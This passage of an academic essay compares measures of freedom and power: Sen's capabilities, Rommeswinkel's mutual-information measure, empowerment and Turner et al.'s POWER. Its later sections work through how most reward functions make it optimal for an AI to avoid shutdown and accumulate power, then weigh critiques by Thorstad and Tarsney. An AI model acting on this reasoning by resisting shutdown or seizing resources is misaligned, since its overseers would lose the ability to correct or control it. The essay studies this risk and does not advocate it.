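In Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, the options that count are capabilities, which Foster explains are people's real freedoms to be and do things that they value and have reason to value, such as being well fed or taking part in a friendship. If there are stairs behind door 3, a person in a wheelchair may lack the capability to use room 3 even though the door is open. Capabilities are hard to measure because they include lives that people could have led but didn't. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, covers health, education and income, but mostly records what people have achieved.

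Sen also distinguishes the opportunities people have from the process by which they choose. Foster illustrates the process side with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. She might have become one because society had already ruled out engineering for her as a woman, because a village chieftain pressured her, or because an official made the choice for her. In each case she has the same job as a graduate who chose teaching freely, but most people would judge her situation differently.

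The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning that it is valuable as such, apart from the particular good things it lets people do. He concludes that we can and should measure how much freedom people have without considering how good their options are. Van Hees reports that Carter also denies that the diversity of options affects how free someone is. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, Carter (2004) argues that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms cause trouble because people confuse freedom with freedom of choice. For example, someone with only one open door is free to go through it but has no choice of doors.

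Charles Taylor made the best-known objection to value-free counting in 1979. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop British drivers many times a day, whereas most people would go to a place of worship at most about once a week. A simple count of restricted acts could therefore make Albania the freer country, which is absurd. A defender of Carter can reply that a ban on religion rules out an enormous number of acts and combinations of acts over a lifetime, while a red light causes only a short delay, so counting may well give the right answer about Albania.

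But the reply depends on how we divide behaviour into separate acts. If room 1 has two chairs, is entering it and sitting down one option or two? Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, cites Robert Sugden's argument that every measure of freedom of choice depends on such divisions. They seem hard to make without some view about which differences matter. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses an impossibility theorem to challenge the starting claim that freedom of choice is valuable in itself.

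### When other people are choosing too

So far, each menu has belonged to one person. But if two colleagues share a calendar with one free slot left, each can take it only if the other doesn't. Rommeswinkel credits Pattanaik with showing in 1994 that menus are not clearly defined in such situations, even in a simple exchange economy.

Sher's solution is the *effective menu*, the set of outcomes a person can achieve while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. He compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. If someone else has the shared bicycle a third of the time, each destination becomes a lottery with a 2/3 chance of getting there and a 1/3 chance of staying at home. But two people may want the bicycle at once only a sixth of the time. It is unavailable more often than that because people who might need it soon keep it in their rooms.

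With six possible destinations, not counting staying at home, owning the bicycle gives a graded count of 6. Sharing it with people who hoard it gives 6 × 2/3 = 4, and sharing it without hoarding would give 6 × 5/6 = 5. So hoarding causes half of the loss of 2, even though the sharing rules are the same in both cases. The scheduling assistants that hold meeting slots just in case cause the same kind of loss.

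However, we cannot measure a group's freedom by adding up its members' effective menus. If neither colleague takes the last slot, it is on both their effective menus, even though only one of them could have it.

Rommeswinkel measures freedom in such interactions directly. He imagines a policy maker who must choose between institutions, and who knows the rules and how people behave under them but not how much they enjoy the results. He calls the rules together with the behaviour a *process*, and gives six axioms for ranking processes:

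- *Rationality.* The policy maker can compare any two processes, and the comparisons never go round in a circle.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in behaviour do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- *Outcome equivalence.* Two processes rank equally if people's strategies give them the same chances of the same outcomes. An available action that nobody takes therefore makes no difference.
- *Lottery independence.* When chance decides everything, the policy maker follows the standard theory of expected utility.
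- *Strategy independence.* The value of letting a person make a choice, rather than leaving it to chance, does not depend on the person's other choices.
- *Subprocess monotonicity.* Improving one part of a process improves the whole, provided the outcomes in that part do not also occur elsewhere.

The proviso in the last axiom is important. Suppose a bus passenger can sit or stand, and the policy maker considers each equally good. Without the proviso, replacing "sit" with "stand" would count as harmless, even though the passenger could then only stand.

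Given these axioms and enough outcomes that matter to each person, Rommeswinkel proves that the policy maker must rank processes by adding up the following score for each person i:

$$U_i=\sum_{s}\theta_i(s)\sum_{x}\rho(x\mid s)\left[v_i(x)+d_i\ln\frac{\rho(x\mid s)}{\rho(x)}\right]$$

Here θ(s) is the probability that the person uses strategy s, ρ(x | s) is the probability of outcome x given that strategy, and ρ(x) is the overall probability of x. The policy maker values the outcome at v(x) and gives freedom the weight d. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information between what the person does and what happens to them. Empowerment has a similar formula but uses the maximum mutual information over all possible θ.

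If the person chooses each available door equally often, the mutual information in OPEN is 2 bits. In NOISY, 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the room remain after the person has chosen, which reduces the mutual information to 0.64 bits.

| Case | Different lotteries | Graded count (Côté) | Flexibility, all rooms equally likely to be wanted (Arrow) | Mutual information in bits (Rommeswinkel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
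| OPEN | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| LOCKED | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| NOISY | 4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| OVERRIDDEN | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| PERMITTED | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual information ranks LOCKED above NOISY, while the other three measures rank NOISY first. The graded count and the flexibility score depend only on how likely people are to get the room they want. Mutual information also falls when people cannot predict where they will end up if they don't get that room.

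However, the mutual information does not depend on whether people get what they intend. Suppose the system always sends the person to the next room along, so that door 1 leads to room 2 and so on. The mutual information is still 2 bits, because each door leads reliably to a different room. The graded count would be 0 for someone who hasn't noticed the pattern, because they would never enter the room they intended, and 4 for someone who has worked it out.

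When people fully control their outcomes, Rommeswinkel's measure equals the entropy of those outcomes, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes had already proposed as a measure of freedom. If people also choose all the outcomes equally often, the measure equals the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. Counting options is therefore reasonable in this special case, which rarely occurs when people share resources.

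Rommeswinkel's main example is the bus system in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law, as he describes it, no passenger had to give up a seat to another. But drivers often made Black passengers give up their seats to white passengers, and the few women who refused were arrested. A list of legal options would miss this difference in freedom, since Black and white passengers had the same legal options. So would a list of physically possible actions, since it would include refusing, although hardly anyone dared to do it. Measuring the difference requires information about how people behaved.

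Suppose half the passengers are Black and all of them give up their seats, while a tenth of white passengers choose to stand. Taken separately, white passengers have 0.47 bits of freedom and Black passengers have none, an average of about 0.23. But Rommeswinkel evaluates the role of passenger before anyone knows the race of the person who will fill it. His formula then gives only 0.09 bits, because race, which the passenger doesn't choose, largely determines who sits, and the formula penalises that discrimination.

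Strangely, the score also rises slightly if more Black passengers refuse and go to jail, because the freedom part of the formula ignores how good or bad an outcome is. The policy maker has to account for the badness of jail separately, through v. The formula also assigns passengers zero freedom if they all stand, whether they prefer to stand or the driver has frightened them into it. Rommeswinkel replies that he is measuring what an institution offers to a role that many different people fill, not the freedom of one person on one occasion. That helps when the people in the role have varied tastes, but if they all behave alike, one would still need to know why.

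### Power that nobody uses

Every measure in the table gives OPEN and PERMITTED the same score, so none of them captures the unused power that Pettit and other republicans count as a loss of freedom. Adding more options or valuing them differently won't make the scores differ, because the two menus are identical.

Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer reply that we can count the probability of interference. If there is a 10 percent chance that the system will stop the person before they enter any room, each room has a grade of 0.9 and PERMITTED scores 3.6. If there is no chance that the system will interfere, the person has lost no freedom.

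This reply seems inadequate when people avoid interference by being careful. A slave who learns to please his master may face very little interference. But Carter and Kramer can also count combinations of actions. Suppose the person in the hall can first criticise the system or keep quiet, and then choose a room. In OPEN there are eight combinations. If the system in PERMITTED would shut every door to a critic, there are only five: the person can keep quiet and enter any of the four rooms, or criticise the system and stay in the hall. They have lost options even if they always keep quiet and the system never shuts a door. Similarly, the slave cannot both speak his mind and go unpunished.

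I think this answers most of the republican challenge in practice, because people with power over others usually would use it under some conditions. The two sides still disagree about people like the kind husband, or Kramer's gentle giant, who could easily rule his village but has no wish to. Estimating probabilities can't settle that disagreement, since both sides agree that such people are very unlikely to interfere.

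The reply also requires probabilities that are hard to estimate. If everyone in the building is polite to the system, it may never stop anyone, and its record will contain no evidence about what it would do to a critic. To find out, someone would have to criticise it or test a copy under conditions it treats as real. Even then, the result might no longer hold if the firm running the system changed its instructions.

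In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Côté (2021) proposes to measure how robustly each option is available, meaning how much the world would have to change before the option disappeared. In OPEN, removing an option might require someone to install locks and connect them to the system. In PERMITTED, the system would only have to decide differently, so the person's options are less secure even if the system is very unlikely to do so. This measure would distinguish the two cases, as republicans want. But it requires a way to measure distance between possible worlds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether changing a system's instructions is a smaller change than installing a new lock.

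## Empowerment: influence measured in bits

*Empowerment* is the most influence an agent could have over what it later perceives if it were free to act in any way, whereas Rommeswinkel's measure depends on what people actually do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* to help explain how animals behave. They wanted a single quantity that could guide an organism towards good situations, because evolution gives an individual very little feedback before it dies. More sugar near a bacterium, a higher social rank for a chimpanzee and a larger bank balance for a person all bring more options. Players of the board game Othello likewise do better on average when they have more moves available. Counting moves isn't enough to measure influence, though, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible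 results.

### Actions as messages

Engineers describe a telephone line or a radio link as a *channel*, which turns each signal sent into a signal received, perhaps with errors. The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information possible between the two. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's surroundings as a channel from its actions to its own sensors:

$$\mathfrak{E}_t=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

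Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, S is what the agent's sensors register after the last action, and p(aⁿ) is the probability that the agent uses each sequence. Because the maximum runs over every possible p(aⁿ), the agent's habits and goals do not affect the result.

In OPEN, a person could send one of four messages, or 2 bits, to a friend watching the rooms by picking a door. In NOISY, some messages would be misread, but over a long series of entries a good code could still carry about 0.64 bits per entry with hardly any errors. The person in the hall moves only once, so they can't use such a code. For a single move, 0.64 bits is an average reduction in uncertainty and doesn't translate directly into a chance of getting what one wants.

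If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. In the first demonstration, an agent in a 10-by-10 maze could move in four directions or stay put. Salge and colleagues report that its empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, depending on where it started. In other words, the 3,125 possible action sequences led to only 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best.

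An effect adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues don't count this as control if the patient never perceives any result. This restriction makes sense for a quantity meant to guide an animal's behaviour, but less so for a measure of people's power, since a voter can affect a town she never visits.

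### Scoring the hall

The person's empowerment is 2 bits in OPEN and PERMITTED, 1 bit in LOCKED, about 0.64 bits in NOISY and 0 bits in OVERRIDDEN. In all five halls, this equals the mutual information when the person picks every available door equally often. If the person in LOCKED could also try a locked door and stay in the hall, their empowerment would rise to 1.58 bits.

Only NOISY needs a longer calculation, which starts with the uncertainty that remains once we know which door the person chose:

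$$H(S\mid A)=-0.7\log_2 0.7-3\times 0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.360+0.997=1.357$$

This uncertainty is the same for every door, so the person cannot reduce it by choosing differently. They can only raise H(S), the overall uncertainty about the room, which peaks at 2 bits when they pick all four doors equally often. The capacity is therefore 2 − 1.357, or about 0.64 bits. The four unreliable doors would have to work about 81 percent of the time to score as high as the two reliable ones in LOCKED.

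### Finding the maximum step by step

The best way to choose is obvious in the hall because the doors are alike. When some actions are less reliable than others, researchers usually find it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto discovered independently in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall.
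3. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

4. Average these values, weighting each action by its probability. The average is the current estimate of the capacity.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
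6. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

(Salge and colleagues use e instead of 2 in the fifth step, the base that matches natural logarithms.) So an action whose results stand out gets a higher probability in the next round. The starting probabilities can be unequal, but none can be zero, because zero stays zero however often it is multiplied.

Suppose a hall has only two doors. Door 1 always leads to room 1. Door 2 leads to room 2 half the time, and otherwise the system sends the person to room 1.

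| Round | Probability of door 1 | Probability of door 2 | d(door 1) | d(door 2) | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The algorithm shifts probability away from the unreliable door until both doors are equally informative. The true capacity always lies between the current estimate and the largest d, so after the first round we know it is between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

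These probabilities are only for calculating the score. They aren't predictions or recommendations about the person's actions. An agent trying to keep its empowerment high would move somewhere it could do many things, but it might not do any of them.

### Agents that can react

The 2005 definition assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance and then carries them out without looking. Suppose a person is walking up to two doors that lead to rooms 1 and 2. The system tosses a coin to decide which door leads to which room, and shows the result on a screen as the person approaches. If the person had to choose "left" or "right" beforehand, they would end up in each room half the time whichever they chose, so their empowerment would be 0. If they can read the screen before choosing, they can get to either room, and their empowerment is 1 bit.

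Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition to agents that react. *Directed information*, in the form that *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) attributes to him, is a sum over time. With slightly simpler notation:

$$I(A_{1:T}\to S_{1:T})=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid S_{1:t-1})$$

Each term measures the information that the actions so far add about the current observation, beyond what earlier observations provided. In the example, walking up to the doors adds nothing, because the person can't affect the coin. Choosing a door after reading the screen adds 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses this version, and measures plasticity by the information flowing in the opposite direction, from observations to actions.

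Salge and colleagues expected reactions to make little difference in most situations while making the calculation much harder. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gives a counterexample in a grid world where the agent can be reset. At the centre of the grid, an agent that follows a fixed plan is more likely to be reset the longer the plan is. Under the older definition, which assumes a fixed plan, the best place is therefore a corridor in one corner. For an agent that can react, the centre is better, and its advantage grows with the length of the plan. People nearly always react to what they see, so a measurement based on fixed plans could seriously understate their influence, and moving them to the corridor might even raise their score.

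### What people could do and what they do

A person in OPEN who always goes to room 1 has 2 bits of empowerment but 0 bits of *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the policy they follow. Someone who goes to room 1 seven times out of ten, and to each of the other rooms once, has 1.36 bits of effective empowerment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares empowerment to a hiker who stays on a summit from which many trails lead down, and effective empowerment to one who keeps setting off down different trails.

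The capacity is clearly better for detecting lost options, since a person with settled tastes should not score the same as a person with no alternatives. But it counts an option in full even when people have good reason not to use it. In Rommeswinkel's example from Montgomery, a white bus passenger could sit or stand, while a Black passenger whom the driver had told to get up could stand or be arrested. Each has two distinguishable outcomes, so each has an empowerment of 1 bit. The effective version gives the Black passenger well under 1 bit, because hardly anyone chose arrest.

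### What people believe they can do

An agent can also be wrong or uncertain about what its actions do. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish *objective* empowerment, calculated from the true effects of the agent's actions, from *subjective* empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about those effects. A lift button that isn't connected to anything gives a passenger no objective empowerment, but up to 1 bit of subjective empowerment if they think it works. An assistant that displays free meeting slots as taken lowers users' subjective empowerment but not their objective empowerment, because the slots would still be available if they asked.

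One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock at the other, with the sides assigned at random. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows which side has the cheese. Once it goes left or right, it is stuck there. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent, because each gives an even chance of cheese or shock. It can therefore choose between two distinguishable options, visiting the cue or gambling on a side, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it gambles, its empowerment falls to 0 bits, because nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

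An observer who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.58 bits from the start. The maze doesn't change when the agent visits the cue, so the extra 0.58 bits come entirely from knowledge. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) shows that, in general, taking more information about the situation into account can raise the average score but never lower it. An AI system could therefore reduce people's subjective empowerment just by making itself harder to understand.

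Wilson and colleagues would prefer to measure *true empowerment*, their term for what an agent can actually do given its real surroundings, its mistaken beliefs and its preferences. They say nobody has yet defined it precisely enough to calculate.

### Estimates for large environments

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every action sequence. With five actions, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, so there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. Researchers therefore have to estimate empowerment for anything much bigger than a maze.

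The simplest method is to try only some of the sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani did this in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) for an agent that could build and dig in a three-dimensional world of blocks. In a world without chance, a sample can miss reachable states but can't add unreachable ones, so the estimate is either correct or too low.

When chance plays a part, having too little data usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose a researcher doesn't know how OVERRIDDEN works and tries each door once. If the four trials lead to four different rooms, the doors appear to give perfect control, and the estimate is 2 bits. The researcher gets the correct answer of 0 only if all four trials lead to the same room, which happens less than 2 percent of the time. The average estimate is about 1.4 bits. The estimate also tends to be too high when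 researchers divide a continuous quantity such as position into many small intervals and have only a few observations in each. Intervals that are too wide make the estimate too low, because they merge outcomes that the agent can tell apart.

Continuous quantities raise another problem. If an agent could set a temperature with unlimited precision and read it back perfectly, it would have infinite empowerment. One must therefore assume some noise and some limit on the strength of the agent's actions. A common shortcut treats the effects as linear and the noise as bell-shaped, which splits the problem into independent directions of influence. If direction i has sensitivity g and receives power P, then

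$$C=\max_{P_i}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+g_iP_i),\qquad \sum_i P_i\le P$$

This is fast to calculate, but the result can be too high or too low if the effects aren't linear, and the choice of power limit can change which of two places scores higher. Suppose an agent in place X has one direction of influence with sensitivity 8, and in place Y has two with sensitivity 3 each. With a power of 1, X scores 1.58 bits and Y 1.32. With a power of 10, X scores 3.17 and Y 4. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a simulated pendulum. An agent with a weak motor scored much higher with the pendulum upright, but with a stronger motor it also scored well with the pendulum hanging straight down.

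For robots with cameras and other complicated systems, researchers train a neural network instead. In the *variational* method, the network sees the outcome and tries to guess the action. If it assigns probability q(a | s) to the action that was really taken, then

$$I(A;S)\ge H(A)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a\mid s)\right]$$

where the last term is an average over many trials. In NOISY, with the person choosing each door equally often, a perfect guesser would give the door matching the room a probability of 0.7 and each other door 0.1, and the formula would give the correct 0.64 bits. A more timid guesser that used 0.4 and 0.2 would give only 0.38. So this method errs on the low side, provided the researchers test the network on trials it did not learn from.

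*Contrastive learning* trains the network to pick which of several possible outcomes actually followed a given action. The usual version also gives an estimate that is too low on average, and the number of outcomes caps that estimate. With 256 outcomes, the cap is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If an assistant reduced someone's influence from 12 bits to 9, both estimates could be close to 8 and the loss would hardly show.

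According to Ji and colleagues, these neural-network methods have so far estimated effective empowerment rather than capacity in large continuous settings. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effective value is a lower bound on the capacity. The difference between two readings is therefore not a lower bound on the loss. If a reading drops from 3 bits to 2 after an assistant arrives, the person may have lost influence, they may have settled into a routine, or the network may be worse at predicting the new situation. These methods are better at showing that someone still has a certain amount of influence than at showing that they have lost some.

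### How far ahead to look, and what to look at

The score depends on the number of steps n. In one step, the maze agent can reach five cells from the middle of a locked three-by-three-cell room, the same number as in an open field, so it scores 2.32 bits in both places. With two steps, it scores 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field. With 100 steps, it still scores 3.17 bits in the room but 14.3 in the field.

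With a longer horizon, the score reflects the locked door but can miss other losses. In a closed area of 100 cells, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so it scores 6.64 bits wherever it stands. An obstacle that made every journey take ten times as long would not change this score, provided the agent could still finish each journey within n steps. Reporting the score for several values of n would help, since a delay appears at short horizons and a permanent barrier at long ones, but this isn't possible when training a system to maximise a single number.

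The score depends just as much on how the outcome is described. OVERRIDDEN scores 0 bits if the outcome is the room the person enters. If the outcome also includes the person's memory of which door they tried, the score is 2 bits, the same as in OPEN, because each door leaves a different memory. Wilson and colleagues had this problem with a standard software version of their maze. That version distinguishes 24 observations, each combining the agent's position, any reward and the state of the cue. Every action then leads to a different set of observations, so the agent has maximum empowerment before it knows anything about the cheese.

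They propose counting only the observations about which the agent has preferences. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly has the designer choose a "sensor" that picks out the relevant parts of the state. Both solutions work for OVERRIDDEN, where we would include the room and leave out the memory. But choosing the sensor requires a judgment about which outcomes matter, and empowerment was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such judgment. Sher's method for ranking menus required the same kind of choice, because someone had to list the attributes that count.

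### Trivial and vital differences

Even with a sensible description, empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally. Suppose an assistant can give the person one of two control panels. The first lets them choose among the four rooms, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. The second sends them to a random room but lets them choose among 1,024 shades of lighting, which gives 10 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would install the second panel. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an interface can give a person arbitrarily many bits of empowerment over details that don't help with any goal they might have. Such an interface can therefore score higher than one through which they could achieve every one of those goals.

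Defenders of empowerment can reply that it was only meant as a rough guide to how well prepared an agent is when nobody knows what it will want. Salge and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis and said the evidence was inconclusive. Ji and colleagues have now proved part of it. In worlds with a finite number of states, an agent's empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to a new goal if the possible goals are spread evenly in all directions. If some kinds of goal are more likely than others, a highly empowered agent may be unable to adapt at all. In continuous worlds, an agent with unlimited empowerment can have almost no ability to adapt. People's goals are not spread evenly. Most people, for example, care much more about leaving a building than about the shade of its lights, so the guarantee probably doesn't apply to them.

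A low score is more informative than a high one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that a person who can reliably achieve any of several goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. To reach whichever of the four rooms they want 70 percent of the time, a person needs at least 0.64 bits, which is exactly the amount they have in NOISY. For 90 percent, they need about 1.37 bits. If we know that someone has only 1 bit of empowerment, we can conclude that they cannot reach the room they want 90 percent of the time, however skilled they are. We can't draw this conclusion from the neural-network methods, because their estimates may be too low.

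### The remote control with unlabelled buttons

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that you don't gain much power if an AI system hands you a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell you what the buttons do. With 1,024 buttons that each have a different effect, your objective empowerment is 10 bits, but your chance of finding the effect you want on the first try is about one in a thousand. The same problem arises in the hall if we take the labels off the doors in OPEN. The capacity is still 2 bits, but a person who wants room 3 has a 25 percent chance of getting it, the same as in OVERRIDDEN.

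The best reply is to calculate empowerment from what the person knows. If they think every arrangement of the rooms is equally likely, every door gives them a 25 percent chance of reaching each room, and their subjective empowerment is 0 bits. If they know where doors 1 and 2 lead but not doors 3 and 4, they have three distinguishable choices, or 1.58 bits. The objection therefore succeeds only against objective empowerment.

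People can also learn by trying their options. Three tries are enough to find out where all four doors lead, as long as the person can come back to the hall each time. Learning 1,024 buttons takes much longer, and no one should experiment with a button that might do something irreversible. If the system rearranges the buttons after every press, experience won't help, but an observer who could see each new arrangement would still calculate 10 bits.

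False labels are harder to detect than missing ones. When the system always sends the person to the next room along, as in the earlier example, their objective empowerment is still 2 bits. If they believe that each door leads to the room on its sign, their subjective empowerment is also 2 bits, so neither measure shows that they never get the room they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that rearranging which outcome follows from which goal leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if nobody achieves any goal any more. Detecting the problem from outside requires comparing the room people wanted with the room they got, and empowerment contains no information about what anyone wanted.

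## Whether one agent's power is another agent's loss

Empowerment depends on what an agent can change, whatever the agent wants. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and asked whether capable AI systems would tend to seek it. Their model has only one agent, and at least two are needed to show whether an AI system's power reduces people's power.

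### Average attainable value

A *reward function* describes a goal by giving every state a number. For a given goal, let V* be the largest total reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, if each step counts γ times as much as the step before it (γ lies between 0 and 1). POWER averages this total over many possible goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

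Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent cannot change which state it is already in. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the person in the hall stays in whichever room they enter. POWER is then the average value of the best they can do, whatever γ is. Let each room's value be an independent random number between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so POWER is 4/5 in OPEN and 2/3 in LOCKED. In OVERRIDDEN the person gets a random room, worth 0.50 on average. NOISY amounts to a 60 percent chance of getting the chosen room and a 40 percent chance of getting a random one, so POWER is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.68.

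For a single choice, this is the same calculation as Arrow's flexibility measure, and the result depends just as much on which goals are likely:

| Case | Values random between 0 and 1 | Exactly one room worth 1, the rest 0 | Exactly one room worth 0, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| LOCKED | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| NOISY | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| OVERRIDDEN | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
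| PERMITTED | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The person needs to be able to reach every room if only one is any good, but if nearly every room will do, a reliable choice between two is enough, so LOCKED is better than NOISY in that case.

POWER can exclude the effect of trivial options, but only if someone first decides which options are trivial. In the earlier empowerment example, one control panel offers a choice of four rooms and the other offers 1,024 shades of lighting in a random room. If every combination of room and shade has its own independent value, the lighting panel scores 0.999 and the room panel scores 0.80. If only the room matters, the lighting panel's score falls to 0.50 and the room panel's stays at 0.80.

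Unlike Arrow's measure, POWER also reflects how long people can keep what they choose. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can stay in one state or visit a second, but must return from the second after one step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 towards 0.58 as γ, the weight on future rewards, rises from 0 towards 1. A colleague who can have the good meeting room only every other week is in a similar position.

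Temporary obstacles hardly affect a patient agent's POWER. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, closing a door that a person can reopen in one step lowers their POWER by at most 0.01, but closing it permanently can lower it far more.

### Why most goals favour open options

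Suppose an AI system can let its operators shut it down, or it can carry on and settle in any of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these four endings. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so carrying on is the best policy in the other 18.

We can show more quickly that carrying on is best in at least half of all orders. If shutdown is best in an order, swapping its reward with room 1's makes carrying on best. Each order in which shutdown is best produces a different order this way, so carrying on must be best in at least as many orders as shutdown.

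Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the paths after one action include a copy of the paths after another, so that states can be paired up to match every path in the smaller set with one in the larger. Suppose also that the agent can't reach those states in some other way. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards to states favour the action with more paths as favour the other. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

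If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, we need to compare only the states or cycles where it could end up, which makes the condition easier to meet. In the video game Pac-Man, colliding with a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's real scoring. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown.

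The symmetry condition is still hard to meet, because irregular randomness in the environment can keep two sets of paths from matching. The theorems also apply to optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally in complicated ones. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for such systems, but they haven't proved it.

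The position with more POWER is not always better for most goals. NOISY has slightly more POWER than LOCKED, but if the rooms have random values, about 61 percent of agents would do better in LOCKED. These are all the agents whose favourite room is 1 or 2, and some whose favourite is closed but who like room 1 or 2 almost as much. POWER also depends on how much better or worse each agent does, and the remaining 39 percent lose enough in LOCKED to pull its average below that of NOISY.

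### From open options to power over people

Turner and colleagues conjecture from these theorems that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this gap is large. Even if power would help with most goals, an agent might not pursue it, and an agent that did might stop far short of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

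Thorstad adds that POWER means being in a good position to achieve goals, and an agent could use that position to save the whales. In the shutdown example, 18 of the 24 orders favour carrying on, but we aren't told what is in the three rooms or whether anyone else needs them. Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce the system's own options, since it could leave the system with fewer agents to interact with.

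How states are counted is also open to question. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. With nine such states and three ordinary rooms, an agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland 75 percent of the time. Designers could then prevent trouble by telling their systems about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all forms of counting sheep alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and it matters little that shutdown is a single state. Measures that count freedoms have the same problem, since someone must decide whether two chairs in a room are one option or two.

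Training doesn't pick a reward function at random from all the possible ways of reassigning rewards to outcomes. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped, however many other crimes were available. Thorstad expects capable AI systems to learn such values too. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan in conversation, but it is weak evidence about how a system would behave while carrying out a long task on its own.

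Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to earlier work by Gallow and Thorstad with a more general model. He assumes that an agent maximises the expected value of the final outcome, and that its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then compares positions by the *lotteries* they offer, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Two of his results apply directly to the hall:

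- *OPEN and LOCKED.* OPEN offers every lottery that LOCKED does, and more. An agent whose favourite room is 3 or 4 chooses OPEN. One whose favourite is 1 or 2 is indifferent and tosses a coin. If no two rooms have the same value, a random agent therefore chooses OPEN 75 percent of the time.
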